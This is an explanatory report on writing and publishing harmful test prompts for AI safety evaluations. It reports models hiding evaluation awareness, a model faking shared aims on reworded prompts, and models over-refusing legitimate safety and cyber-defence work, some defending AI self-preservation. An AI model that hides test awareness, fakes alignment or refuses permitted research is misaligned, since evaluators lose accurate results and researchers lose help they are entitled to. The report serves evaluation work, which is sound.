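With w = 20%, a measured ASR of 8% could mean a true rate of up to 10%. But w is hard to measure, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 2.3%. But when testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

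If w is 2.3%, the true ASR could be at most about 2% higher than the measured one, in relative terms. If w is 45.5%, it could be up to 83% higher. The second figure may be too pessimistic, since asking a model about testing can make it suspect a test when it hadn't before. However, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that a pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, using a tool that translates internal activity into text, also found cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so.

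**Familiar prompts.** Models may also recognise a test because it resembles their training data. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one set of artificial tests, the model mentioned being tested in 20% of cases at first and 80% after the later stages of training. Anthropic found that those tests closely resembled ones it had used in training.

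The same review describes an assessment of Opus 4.6 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The model pretended to share its developers' aims on reworded versions of some published test prompts, but not on the originals. METR interpreted this as a sign that training had fitted the model to those particular prompts. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so a tester who still uses it could make the same comparison by rewording each request, keeping it just as blunt, and checking whether the model refuses the new versions as often as the originals.

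## Why do capable models refuse this work, and who gets a model that will do it?

A tester who wants to reword AdvBench's 520 requests, or write more realistic ones, needs a model that will do it. Some capable models do this work. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote harmful prompts for SafeMT, and GPT-5.1 rewrote AdvBench for Golchin and Wetter. Others refuse some or all of it. Kumar and colleagues turned to a helpful-only model after two similar models refused many of their tasks, and SafeMT's generators sometimes wrote refusals into the dialogues.

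### The model can't check who is asking

A request for test prompts looks much like a request for help with a crime. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for models that handle images, defines 36 risk categories for image generators and needed harmful instructions for each. A request to a chatbot for a batch of such instructions could come from a university or from a person looking for ideas. The model receives only the text, so it can't check for ethics approval or find out what will happen to the output.

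The tester can explain the purpose, but so can anyone else. Bayes' rule shows how much an explanation should count:

odds of honesty after a claim = odds before × (share of honest users who make the claim ÷ share of dishonest users who make it)

Suppose 90% of the people who ask for harmful prompts are honest, which means odds of 9 to 1. If 10% of honest users and 40% of dishonest ones mention safety research, the odds that someone who mentions it is honest are 9 × (10 ÷ 40), or 2.25 to 1. That is a 69% chance, down from 90%, so a cautious model would have reason to refuse these users more often. Passing an identity check raises the odds because liars find it hard to pass. If half of the honest users and 1% of the dishonest ones pass, the odds for someone who passes are 9 × (50 ÷ 1), or 450 to 1.

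These figures are invented, and models don't necessarily make this calculation. But a model trained on many examples of false claims could learn to behave as if it did.

### How often do models refuse legitimate safety work?

Nobody seems to have measured how often current models refuse to write test prompts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the largest related study, covers 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all of them were legitimate.

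| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With both | 50.0% |

Attack vocabulary means words such as "exploit" and "payload". In a statement of authorisation, the user might mention being on the defending team. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software, but none of the requests about reading system logs.

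The difference in vocabulary is too large to be chance, but it explains few of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack vocabulary. Those requests account for about 37 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals came from requests with none of the listed words. The 50% figure is much weaker evidence because it seems to come from only about ten requests, and the true rate could be from roughly 20% to 80%.

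Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without attack vocabulary as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted existing requests by keyword instead of wording each one both ways, so the two groups also differ in subject. Their evidence on authorisation is better. When they reworded the refused requests to remove the statement of authorisation, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification signals that the request is sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

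They also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used only attack vocabulary and statements of authorisation ranked a random refused request above a random answered one 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. One that used embeddings of the whole request did so 83% of the time. The models seem to react more to the overall subject of a request than to individual cues. Rewording a request for fraud prompts may therefore not help a tester much, because the request is still about fraud.

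The study has some limits as evidence about test writing. Its models date from 2024, and its refusals include vague answers. A program identified refusals by matching phrases, a method that misses some refusals and mislabels some other answers as refusals.

A smaller experiment, described in the forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, comes closer to the tester's work. Its author asked four models to turn 100 harmful requests from HarmBench into harmless ones of the same length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave poor or incomplete results, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. These differences suggest that safety training doesn't inevitably lead to refusal. Still, this was a quick test of one task by one person, and all four models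 are old.

### When models refuse to study other models

The UK AI Security Institute found refusals in more recent models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had each model act as a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks that included generating training data, summarising experiments and choosing monitors. Some of the research aimed to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities. The institute was looking for sabotage and found none, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and the researchers saw no similar refusals from GPT-5.

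Whether a model refused depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Some replies objected to that purpose, for example by defending a model's self-preservation as valid. Others objected that an AI system shouldn't help to train itself, or that such a broad change needed human approval. When the researchers changed the task to concern a different model, the overall refusal rate stayed about the same.

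Researchers would probably meet refusals less often in ordinary work than in these tests. Souly and colleagues based the safety-related tasks on earlier conversations with the two models that refused most, and designed them to draw unusual behaviour. Another model played the user, and its instructions to look for misconduct sometimes led it to make a harmless task sound worse. It once turned a project on improving mathematics into one on doing pupils' homework for them.

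The researchers also ran into a refusal in their own work when they asked Sonnet 4.5 to format text describing their test scenarios. The model refused to assist with research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. This is only one case, but it's very close to what a prompt writer needs, and the task was only formatting.

In a second case, a researcher wanted to edit conversation records so that models would report being in real use when they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 refused at first, then helped after the researcher added a file explaining why the research mattered. The early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the file. A detailed explanation can therefore work when a short claim might not, but testers can't rely on it.

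### What a refusal does to the test

A generator that refuses everything wastes the tester's time but doesn't distort the results. Partial refusal is worse, because the generator is likely to refuse the most serious requests and leave a milder test. Suppose a tester wants 1,000 prompts about fraud and 1,000 about weapons. The target model fails on 10% of the fraud prompts and 2% of the weapons prompts, so its attack success rate (ASR) on the full set would be 6%. If the generator refuses to write 10% of the fraud prompts and 60% of the weapons prompts, the tester ends up with 900 and 400. The ASR rises to 7.5%, although the target model hasn't changed:

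(900 × 0.10 + 400 × 0.02) ÷ 1,300 = 0.075

The tester can correct this imbalance by reporting each category separately or asking another generator for the missing prompts. Milder prompts within a category are harder to notice. A generator that avoids specific details about weapons may still supply 1,000 prompts, so counting them won't reveal the problem. The incomplete results from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the forum test show why a tester should read a sample of the output even when the generator never refuses.

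### Four sources of a willing generator

A tester can use a company's internal helpful-only model, a model with published weights, or an account that a company has approved for sensitive work, or can work inside the company. The table compares these options.

| Source | Quality | Can others repeat the work? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal helpful-only model | Close to the company's best | Only with the company's permission | Low |
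| Open-weight model | Usually behind the best closed models | Yes | High |
| Approved account | High, in the approved fields | Only other approved users | Limited |
| Place inside a company | Potentially the highest | Hardly anyone | Depends on the contract |

A company's own helpful-only model should write the strongest prompts because it has recent capabilities and does not refuse the task. Companies have given government testers more access than the public gets. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says deeper access makes government red teaming more effective. Independent researchers have had fewer options. In 2025, Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program offered them free use of its public models for safety research but no access to unreleased models, which would presumably include a helpful-only version of a current Claude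 model.

If the company uses one to test its own products, the generator and the target are close relatives, which can bias the scores.

**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it locally without an account, so the company that made it can't suspend a researcher's access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why so much independent red teaming used Meta's Llama models. The downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas a company can change or retire a model it hosts. Someone who publishes a dataset can therefore name the exact model and settings that generated it, and others can use them to produce a comparable set.

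These models also refuse, though perhaps less often. In the cyber-defence study, Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5%. A tester who chooses an open model mainly because it refuses less may get prompts that reflect less knowledge of the subject. That probably matters little for a fake bank message, but it could matter a lot for a technical subject where a weaker model gets the details wrong.

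People who use open weights still partly depend on the developer, because the weights come with a licence. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended a user's right to the model if they used its output in certain intellectual property lawsuits.

**Approved accounts.** The company that runs a model can check a user's identity, which gives it evidence the model lacks, and then relax some of the safeguards. The user gets a leading model but has to accept the company's conditions, which often let it keep records of what the user types. A tester who plans to use the prompts on that company's models may not want the company to have a copy beforehand.

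Evaluators who work in an AI company's offices may see models before release and read internal test results. They can also check how the company wrote its own prompts, which outsiders rarely can. But readers usually have to trust their conclusions, because few other people have the access needed to repeat the work.

### What the current rules cover

Anthropic, for example, sells one model under two sets of rules. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only through two verification programmes, one for security and one for the life sciences.

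The safeguards make little difference on many tasks. On a benchmark of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards matter much more to someone whose whole job falls within a restricted area.

The security programme has three levels, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a support page updated in October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The middle level is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks on computer systems and allows up to 75 users. The highest covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application for this level together with the US government.

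The programme's middle level is called "Red Team Access", but "red team" here means attacking computer networks with permission, not testing language models. The page doesn't mention writing prompts for AI safety tests. A tester could perhaps use the programme for prompts about cyberattacks, but not for prompts about fraud, hate speech or weapons, because it changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's general usage policy still applies in full, and all levels prohibit any request with stated malicious intent. Read literally, that prohibition would cover many of the blunt prompts in datasets such as AdvBench.

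Approval doesn't guarantee a willing model either. Anthropic warns that users may still meet refusals and automatic blocks on work that their level allows.

Other Anthropic rules treat attacks on its computer systems differently from tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which sets out how outsiders may look for and report security flaws, excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. One version of Anthropic's bug bounty rules also excludes harmful output, though it gives an email address for reporting it. Researchers who test a model's behaviour therefore can't rely on the protections these policies give people who look for security flaws, although the exclusions don't forbid the research.

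Arrangements for evaluators inside companies are newer. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff.

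Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it considers a cut justified. This gives Anthropic a reason not to require unjustified cuts, though readers still can't see what was removed.

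A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have described their tasks in some detail:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether anyone would notice.
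- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Neither Apollo nor Transluce lists writing harmful prompts as a task. Apollo's work will need test scenarios of some kind, and Transluce could find that OpenAI's prompts are repetitive or unrealistic. But both teams are mainly studying whether a model pursues aims of its own. Testing whether a model helps a fraudster is different, and still requires a large set of harmful requests.

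Critics consider OpenAI's arrangement too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, so outsiders should at least learn what the evaluators couldn't see.

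### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and 22 other researchers proposed two kinds for AI. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith. Under a technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did.

They argue that companies' terms of service deter honest researchers as well as criminals. At the time of their study, leading companies' terms prohibited many kinds of safety testing. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist who investigated whether Midjourney copied existing images lost several accounts and hundreds of dollars. In the United States, a company might also sue under laws against computer misuse or bypassing copyright protections.

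Longpre and colleagues report that fear of having their accounts suspended may lead researchers to choose milder subjects or share their findings only with close contacts. Public collections of test prompts could therefore lack the most serious harms. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do safety research, so it can't show how many others stayed away from the field.

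The proposal would protect only researchers who obey the law, protect users' privacy and report flaws promptly, usually keeping the details confidential for up to 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection. To avoid favouritism, universities or nonprofits could decide who gets protected access and take responsibility for misuse by the people they approve. Longpre and colleagues particularly object to rules that let the company decide who is acting in good faith. The version of Anthropic's bug bounty rules mentioned above leaves that decision to Anthropic's "final and sole discretion", though Anthropic generally presumes good faith if a researcher follows the rules.

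Companies have made some changes. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still considered the protection's scope unclear. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same research, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, concludes that none of the seven companies studied offered comprehensive protection. The study covers company policies from early 2024, so it is a poor guide to the details of today's rules.

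In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. They want these to be narrow enough to preserve accountability when an audit causes harm.

A safe harbour protects a tester who asks for 1,000 prompts about weapons, but it doesn't make the model write them. Because it is a company's promise, it also doesn't protect anyone from criminal charges, which could matter if a test involves images that are illegal to create. A tester who wants protection and a closed model that will write the prompts needs both a safe harbour and some form of special access.

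### The case for restricting access

The main argument for restriction is that a model willing to write harmful requests will usually answer them too, and a company can't easily separate the two abilities. Anthropic says it limits Mythos because people could misuse its skills in cybersecurity and biology to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. If a company gives such a model to thousands of testers, a criminal could gain access by stealing one password.

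Honest testers can also make mistakes. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes incidents that began in cybersecurity evaluations, where testers sometimes reduce a model's normal controls to find out what it can do. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on the test environment alone to keep the model away from outside systems. This is a good reason to be strict about models that can act on a network, but a weaker reason to restrict a generator that only writes text and doesn't need an internet connection.

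Some evidence suggests that selective access can work. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The chosen firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The number that attackers exploited didn't change, so the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped criminals.

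This doesn't show that a wider release would have caused harm, because nobody tried one. It also concerns software flaws, not test prompts. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms operate under different disclosure rules.

### Does selective access favour insiders?

In the same study, independent researchers, who often earn money by finding flaws in other companies' software, couldn't use the new model. Those who had worked only on the chosen firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. They stayed in the market but moved away from the firms that had the better tool. If something similar happened in safety testing, the companies with the best generators would increasingly test themselves, and outsiders would concentrate on models that were easier to study.

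Longpre and colleagues had raised a related concern two years earlier. They wrote that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get access, while people without such contacts might never get a reply. A company that chooses its own testers can also favour, even unintentionally, the ones least likely to embarrass it.

Formal programmes are fairer in some ways because they publish their criteria. An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic's security programme and should get a decision on the lowest level within about two days. But the criteria for the middle level suit established organisations. A small security firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A sociologist who studies online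 fraud would have none of these, although she might write better fraud prompts than a security firm. Every practitioner Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had a computer science background, which suggests that the field already has too few people like her.

One way to include such people would be to give them the prompts without giving them the model. Anthropic's security programme similarly allows an approved company to use Claude for a customer, who receives finished work that the company's staff have reviewed but never gives the model instructions. A university or public body could do the same for test prompts by running a helpful-only generator on the sociologist's taxonomy and sending her the results. She would lose some control over the instructions, and others could repeat the work only through the same body. But she could still choose the harms herself, and the body would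 not need to give her the model's answers.

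## What harm can the data do, and should it be published?

If a university gives the sociologist a thousand fraud prompts, she will probably want to publish them with her results so that other researchers can check her work. Whether she should depends mostly on what is in the file. A finished test can contain plain harmful requests, prompts that have already succeeded against a particular model, the harmful answers, and a list of sensitive keywords, and some of these would help a criminal much more than others.

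### What would a wrongdoer gain?

A test prompt that simply asks for a fake bank message gives a fraudster almost no help, because he already has the idea and could type the request himself in ten seconds.

Test prompts and keyword lists can sometimes do harm on their own. A long list might give ideas to someone who hadn't settled on a crime, and a detailed prompt can itself contain harmful information. For example, if a question about a weapon names an obscure material and explains why it is hard to handle, the reader learns something even if no model answers. Generators write more realistic prompts when they work from long articles or published sources, but this also makes the prompts riskier to publish.

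A published prompt that works saves a criminal some trial and error. If 5% of the prompts on a subject work, he needs 20 attempts on average to find one. With the published prompt he needs only one, and he avoids the 19 refusals that might have led the company hosting the model to suspend his account. The advantage usually doesn't last, because a company can fix a model it hosts. But it can't fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a successful prompt may work on those for years.

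The harmful answers are usually the part of the data most useful to a criminal, who can use them without a model. A convincing fake bank message, for example, can still be sent after the model that wrote it is fixed. Someone could also train an open model on a large set of harmful questions and helpful answers so that it refuses less. Answers can contain personal details too. In the 2022 experiment at DeepMind, at least one reply included a private mobile number, and publishing the replies in full would have spread it further.

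But without the answers, outsiders can't check the judge, whose mistakes can change the attack success rate (ASR) severalfold. A reasonable compromise is to publish the judge's verdict on every answer and show the answers themselves only to a few reviewers.

**Keyword lists.** A list of sensitive words mainly helps people avoid a filter. Anyone who has the list can check a message against it before sending and change the words that match. A censor can also use the list to block a subject. For example, protest slogans that researchers compiled to study censorship could be added to the filter they were studying.

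Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, now lets platforms judge an encrypted group chat by its picture, its description or coded terms backed by a British police report. If those terms were published, abusers would learn which ones to stop using. If they are kept secret, members of an innocent group can't challenge the list because they can't see it. A secret list that included an ambiguous word, such as the slang term for heroin discussed earlier, could affect far more innocent people than guilty ones. Ofcom acknowledges that judging groups this way may interfere significantly with privacy.

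### Open, gated, hidden or withheld

Open release makes it much easier for outsiders to find mistakes. Researchers could count AdvBench's near-duplicates and correct wrong labels in BeaverTails because anyone can download both datasets.

Researchers can instead withhold the prompts. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, wrote 200 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and chose not to release the full set, "to prevent misuse". They told the affected developers about their findings before publication. They argue that others can still reproduce the work because the paper describes the method.

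Another team could use the method to write 200 new prompts, but if it got a different result, it couldn't tell whether the models or the prompts caused the difference. It also couldn't check the original set for harmless or vague prompts, each of which could move the ASR by half a percentage point. Withholding the prompts also gives only limited protection, because the researchers generated them with SAGE-RT, a published method that anyone with a model that will generate such prompts could try.

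Withholding the prompts seems right for this subject, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous prompt once it is published. A few specialists could check 200 prompts in private instead.

Gated release, or giving the data only to people who apply and accept conditions, lets more people check the work, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of users. Suppose each user has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the file, perhaps by losing a laptop. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 10% with 20 users (1 − 0.995²⁰) and about 63% with 200. Gating a popular dataset is therefore more likely to delay its spread than to prevent it, although the delay may give developers enough time to fix their models.

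A hidden test set lets many people use the results without seeing the prompts. The best-known example in safety testing is probably AILuminate, which covers 12 hazard categories. MLCommons, which runs it, lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers produced more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, which left enough for both sets. The table shows the options described in MLCommons' *Technical Users*.

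| Test | Prompts | Access to the prompts | Judge | Results publishable under the MLCommons name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open licence | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons licence | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons licence | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Secret | Private | Yes |

Outsiders can use the practice prompts to estimate what share of the secret official prompts are faulty. If they read 400 practice prompts and find that 5% are faulty, the rate in the official set is probably between 3% and 7%. This works only if MLCommons divided the prompts between the two sets at random.

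Safety tests need this kind of checking even when their builders are careful. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the builders of AILuminate's predecessor found problems that would have given people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for AILuminate, and many more problems emerged over the following months.

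A hidden set of prompts may also not stay secret. Anyone testing a model that runs on a company's own servers has to send the company the prompts, so their secrecy depends on the company's promise not to store them or train on them.

### Do models train on the tests?

Training on a published test is called contamination. In mathematics, it lets a model memorise answers. In a safety test, it teaches the model to refuse particular prompts, which is not bad in itself. The trouble is that the score no longer shows how the model handles other requests. If a model has learned to refuse a share c of the test prompts and treats the rest as it would new ones, then:

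measured ASR = (1 − c) × ASR on new prompts

A model that fails on 10% of new prompts but has learned to refuse 60% of the test prompts would have a measured attack success rate (ASR) of only 4%.

Developers can train on test prompts without intending to cheat. They need harmful prompts for safety training, and public datasets are a convenient source. Dataset builders also copy from one another, so a developer who excludes AdvBench may still train on AdvBench prompts copied into another collection. Some builders put a unique code in their files so that developers can find and remove them, but this doesn't work if someone copies the prompts without the code.

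Direct measurements of contamination in safety tests are hard to find. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, warn that developers may over-optimise for fixed tests and get a false sense of security, but they don't measure this effect. The best recent evidence is the METR and Anthropic findings described earlier, about two Claude models that training had apparently made familiar with particular tests. Both cases mainly concern whether a model behaves deceptively or pursues its own aims, so they don't show how common contamination is in tests made of plain harmful requests.

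A test with public and hidden halves can help show whether a model has learned the published prompts. AIwire (2024) reported at AILuminate's launch that none of the tested models had advance knowledge of the prompts. Newer models may have seen the practice half but should not have seen the official one. Suppose a newer model has an ASR of 2% on the practice prompts and 3% on the official ones. With 12,000 independent prompts in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 percentage points, so the gap would be good evidence that the model had learned the practice prompts. If repetition made each half worth only 1,200 independent prompts, the margin would be about 1.2 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

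The tester would have to use the same judge for both halves, which is possible with the online practice test. MLCommons doesn't allow companies to publish practice results under its name, so MLCommons is probably best placed to publish the comparison.

For most plain requests, protecting the test is a better reason for secrecy than keeping the prompts from criminals. The sociologist could publish a random half of her fraud prompts and keep the rest for later tests. Other researchers could then look for faults in the published half, and she could check whether newer models, which may have been trained on it, did suspiciously better on it than on the secret half.

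### Material that is illegal to make or keep

A tester can go to prison for making or possessing some kinds of data, even if nobody else sees it. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. In the UK, it is illegal to make, possess or distribute sexual abuse images of children, including AI-generated ones, as the government explains in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

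There is a strong case for testing whether image generators will produce child sexual abuse imagery. The factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes this material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 in 2024, a figure calculated from the published rate of increase.

But if a tester asks an image generator for such an image and the model complies, the tester has committed the offence of making one, and deleting the image doesn't undo that. Hanson (2025), writing as a Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing for this material or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

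Parliament has since passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). Sections 111 and 112, which deal with testing, came into force on 29 June. They allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence if they face prosecution. A tester has no new protection until the regulations exist and the government has authorised that tester.

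The regulations can set conditions and fees, allow the government to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking a condition a crime punishable with a fine. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records an assurance to the House of Lords that the conditions would be rigorous.

The possible defence also covers extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and some offences that involve only text. One of the text offences is possessing any item that contains advice about sexually abusing children. A chatbot's harmful answer, saved with the other test results, could be such an item, so a tester who never uses an image generator could still break the law by keeping a complete record. Hanson argues in the letter that authorised testers should be able to test for material such as advice on grooming techniques.

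The prompts themselves might also cause legal trouble. The Act makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make or possess a "thing" made or adapted to create such images or help create them. A "thing" can be electronic information, so a literal reading might include a file of prompts written for this purpose. The factsheet says that the offence targets people who optimise AI models to produce abuse images and won't criminalise AI developers, so an honest tester seems unlikely to be prosecuted. The offence had not come into force by August 2026, but it is a good reason to get legal advice before writing the prompts.

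The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible authorised testers. The Act doesn't rule out university researchers, but whether they can be authorised will depend on how the government writes and applies the regulations. BBC News' *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners want the government to go further.

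The safest choice for most dataset builders is to leave this category out and say so clearly. If they don't disclose the omission, a reader could mistake a good overall score for evidence that the model is safe in this area too.

### Who has to read it all?

Authorised testers may also need psychological support. The UK government plans an expert group to try to prevent leaks of illegal material and support researchers whom the testing could affect emotionally, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). Anthropic's 2022 project gave its crowdworkers warnings and ways to opt out. These measures show that governments and companies take the risk seriously, but not how many testers are harmed or which safeguards help.

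Content moderators, who review similar material for social media companies, are probably the closest comparison to red teamers. Some moderators have sued over post-traumatic stress that they blamed on the work. Red teamers face an additional strain because they have to invent the requests. To write grooming prompts, for example, they have to think like an abuser.

Using a language model to write the prompts spares people from writing them, but it can also give people more to read. Suppose a team needs 2,000 prompts. If people write them and a colleague checks each one, the team writes 2,000 prompts and reads 2,000. If a model generates 4,000 candidates and two people review each, the team writes none but does 8,000 readings.

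The target models' answers give reviewers far more to read than the prompts do. The 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests produced 3,000 responses for annotators to label. At the same rate, 2,000 prompts would produce 60,000. An automated judge can label most of these, and people could read a sample of 150 responses from each of 15 models, or 2,250 in total. That may be too few to reveal a biased judge, so protecting the reviewers can conflict with checking the results properly.

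Using a model to write the prompts may also shift the harm from the people who write them to the people who review them. Anthropic's crowdworkers could choose their topics, so someone who found violence upsetting could write about fraud instead, but a reviewer usually has to read whatever the model produced. A team can restore some of that choice by sorting the prompts by category first and letting reviewers decline a category without giving a reason. It can also spread the worst categories among several people and pay for psychological support.

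Whether generating test prompts with a model reduces people's exposure to harmful text depends mostly on how much of the output they have to read. A team could track this by recording how many harmful prompts and answers each person reads, as well as how many hours they work.

### The people named in hate prompts

A hateful prompt can do harm before any model answers it, because the prompt itself may be abuse. A published page of insults about a religious or ethnic group can hurt members of that group who read it, and it gives other people ready-made abuse to post. By contrast, a prompt that asks for help with fraud doesn't hurt its potential victims just by being public.

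A dataset builder can publish the sentence templates separately from the list of groups. Testers can easily recombine them, and casual readers and search engines are less likely to find finished insults. This works less well for insults that apply to only one group, which general tests often miss. Leaving a group out of the test isn't a good alternative, because then nobody would learn whether the model generates insults about it.

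Members of a targeted group are often best able to recognise insults against it, but reviewing them means reading abuse about themselves. A team that asks for their help should tell them in advance what they will read, pay them properly and make it easy to stop. It should also ask them whether to publish the prompts, since they would face the consequences.

Hate prompts can also put a group's name on a keyword list. If the name appears mostly in hateful prompts, a model asked to pick out the sensitive words may include it. A filter that uses the list would then block some of the group's own conversations about its history, its religion or the abuse it receives. Before using the list, a tester can run it on harmless text written by members of the group and remove the words that cause false alarms.
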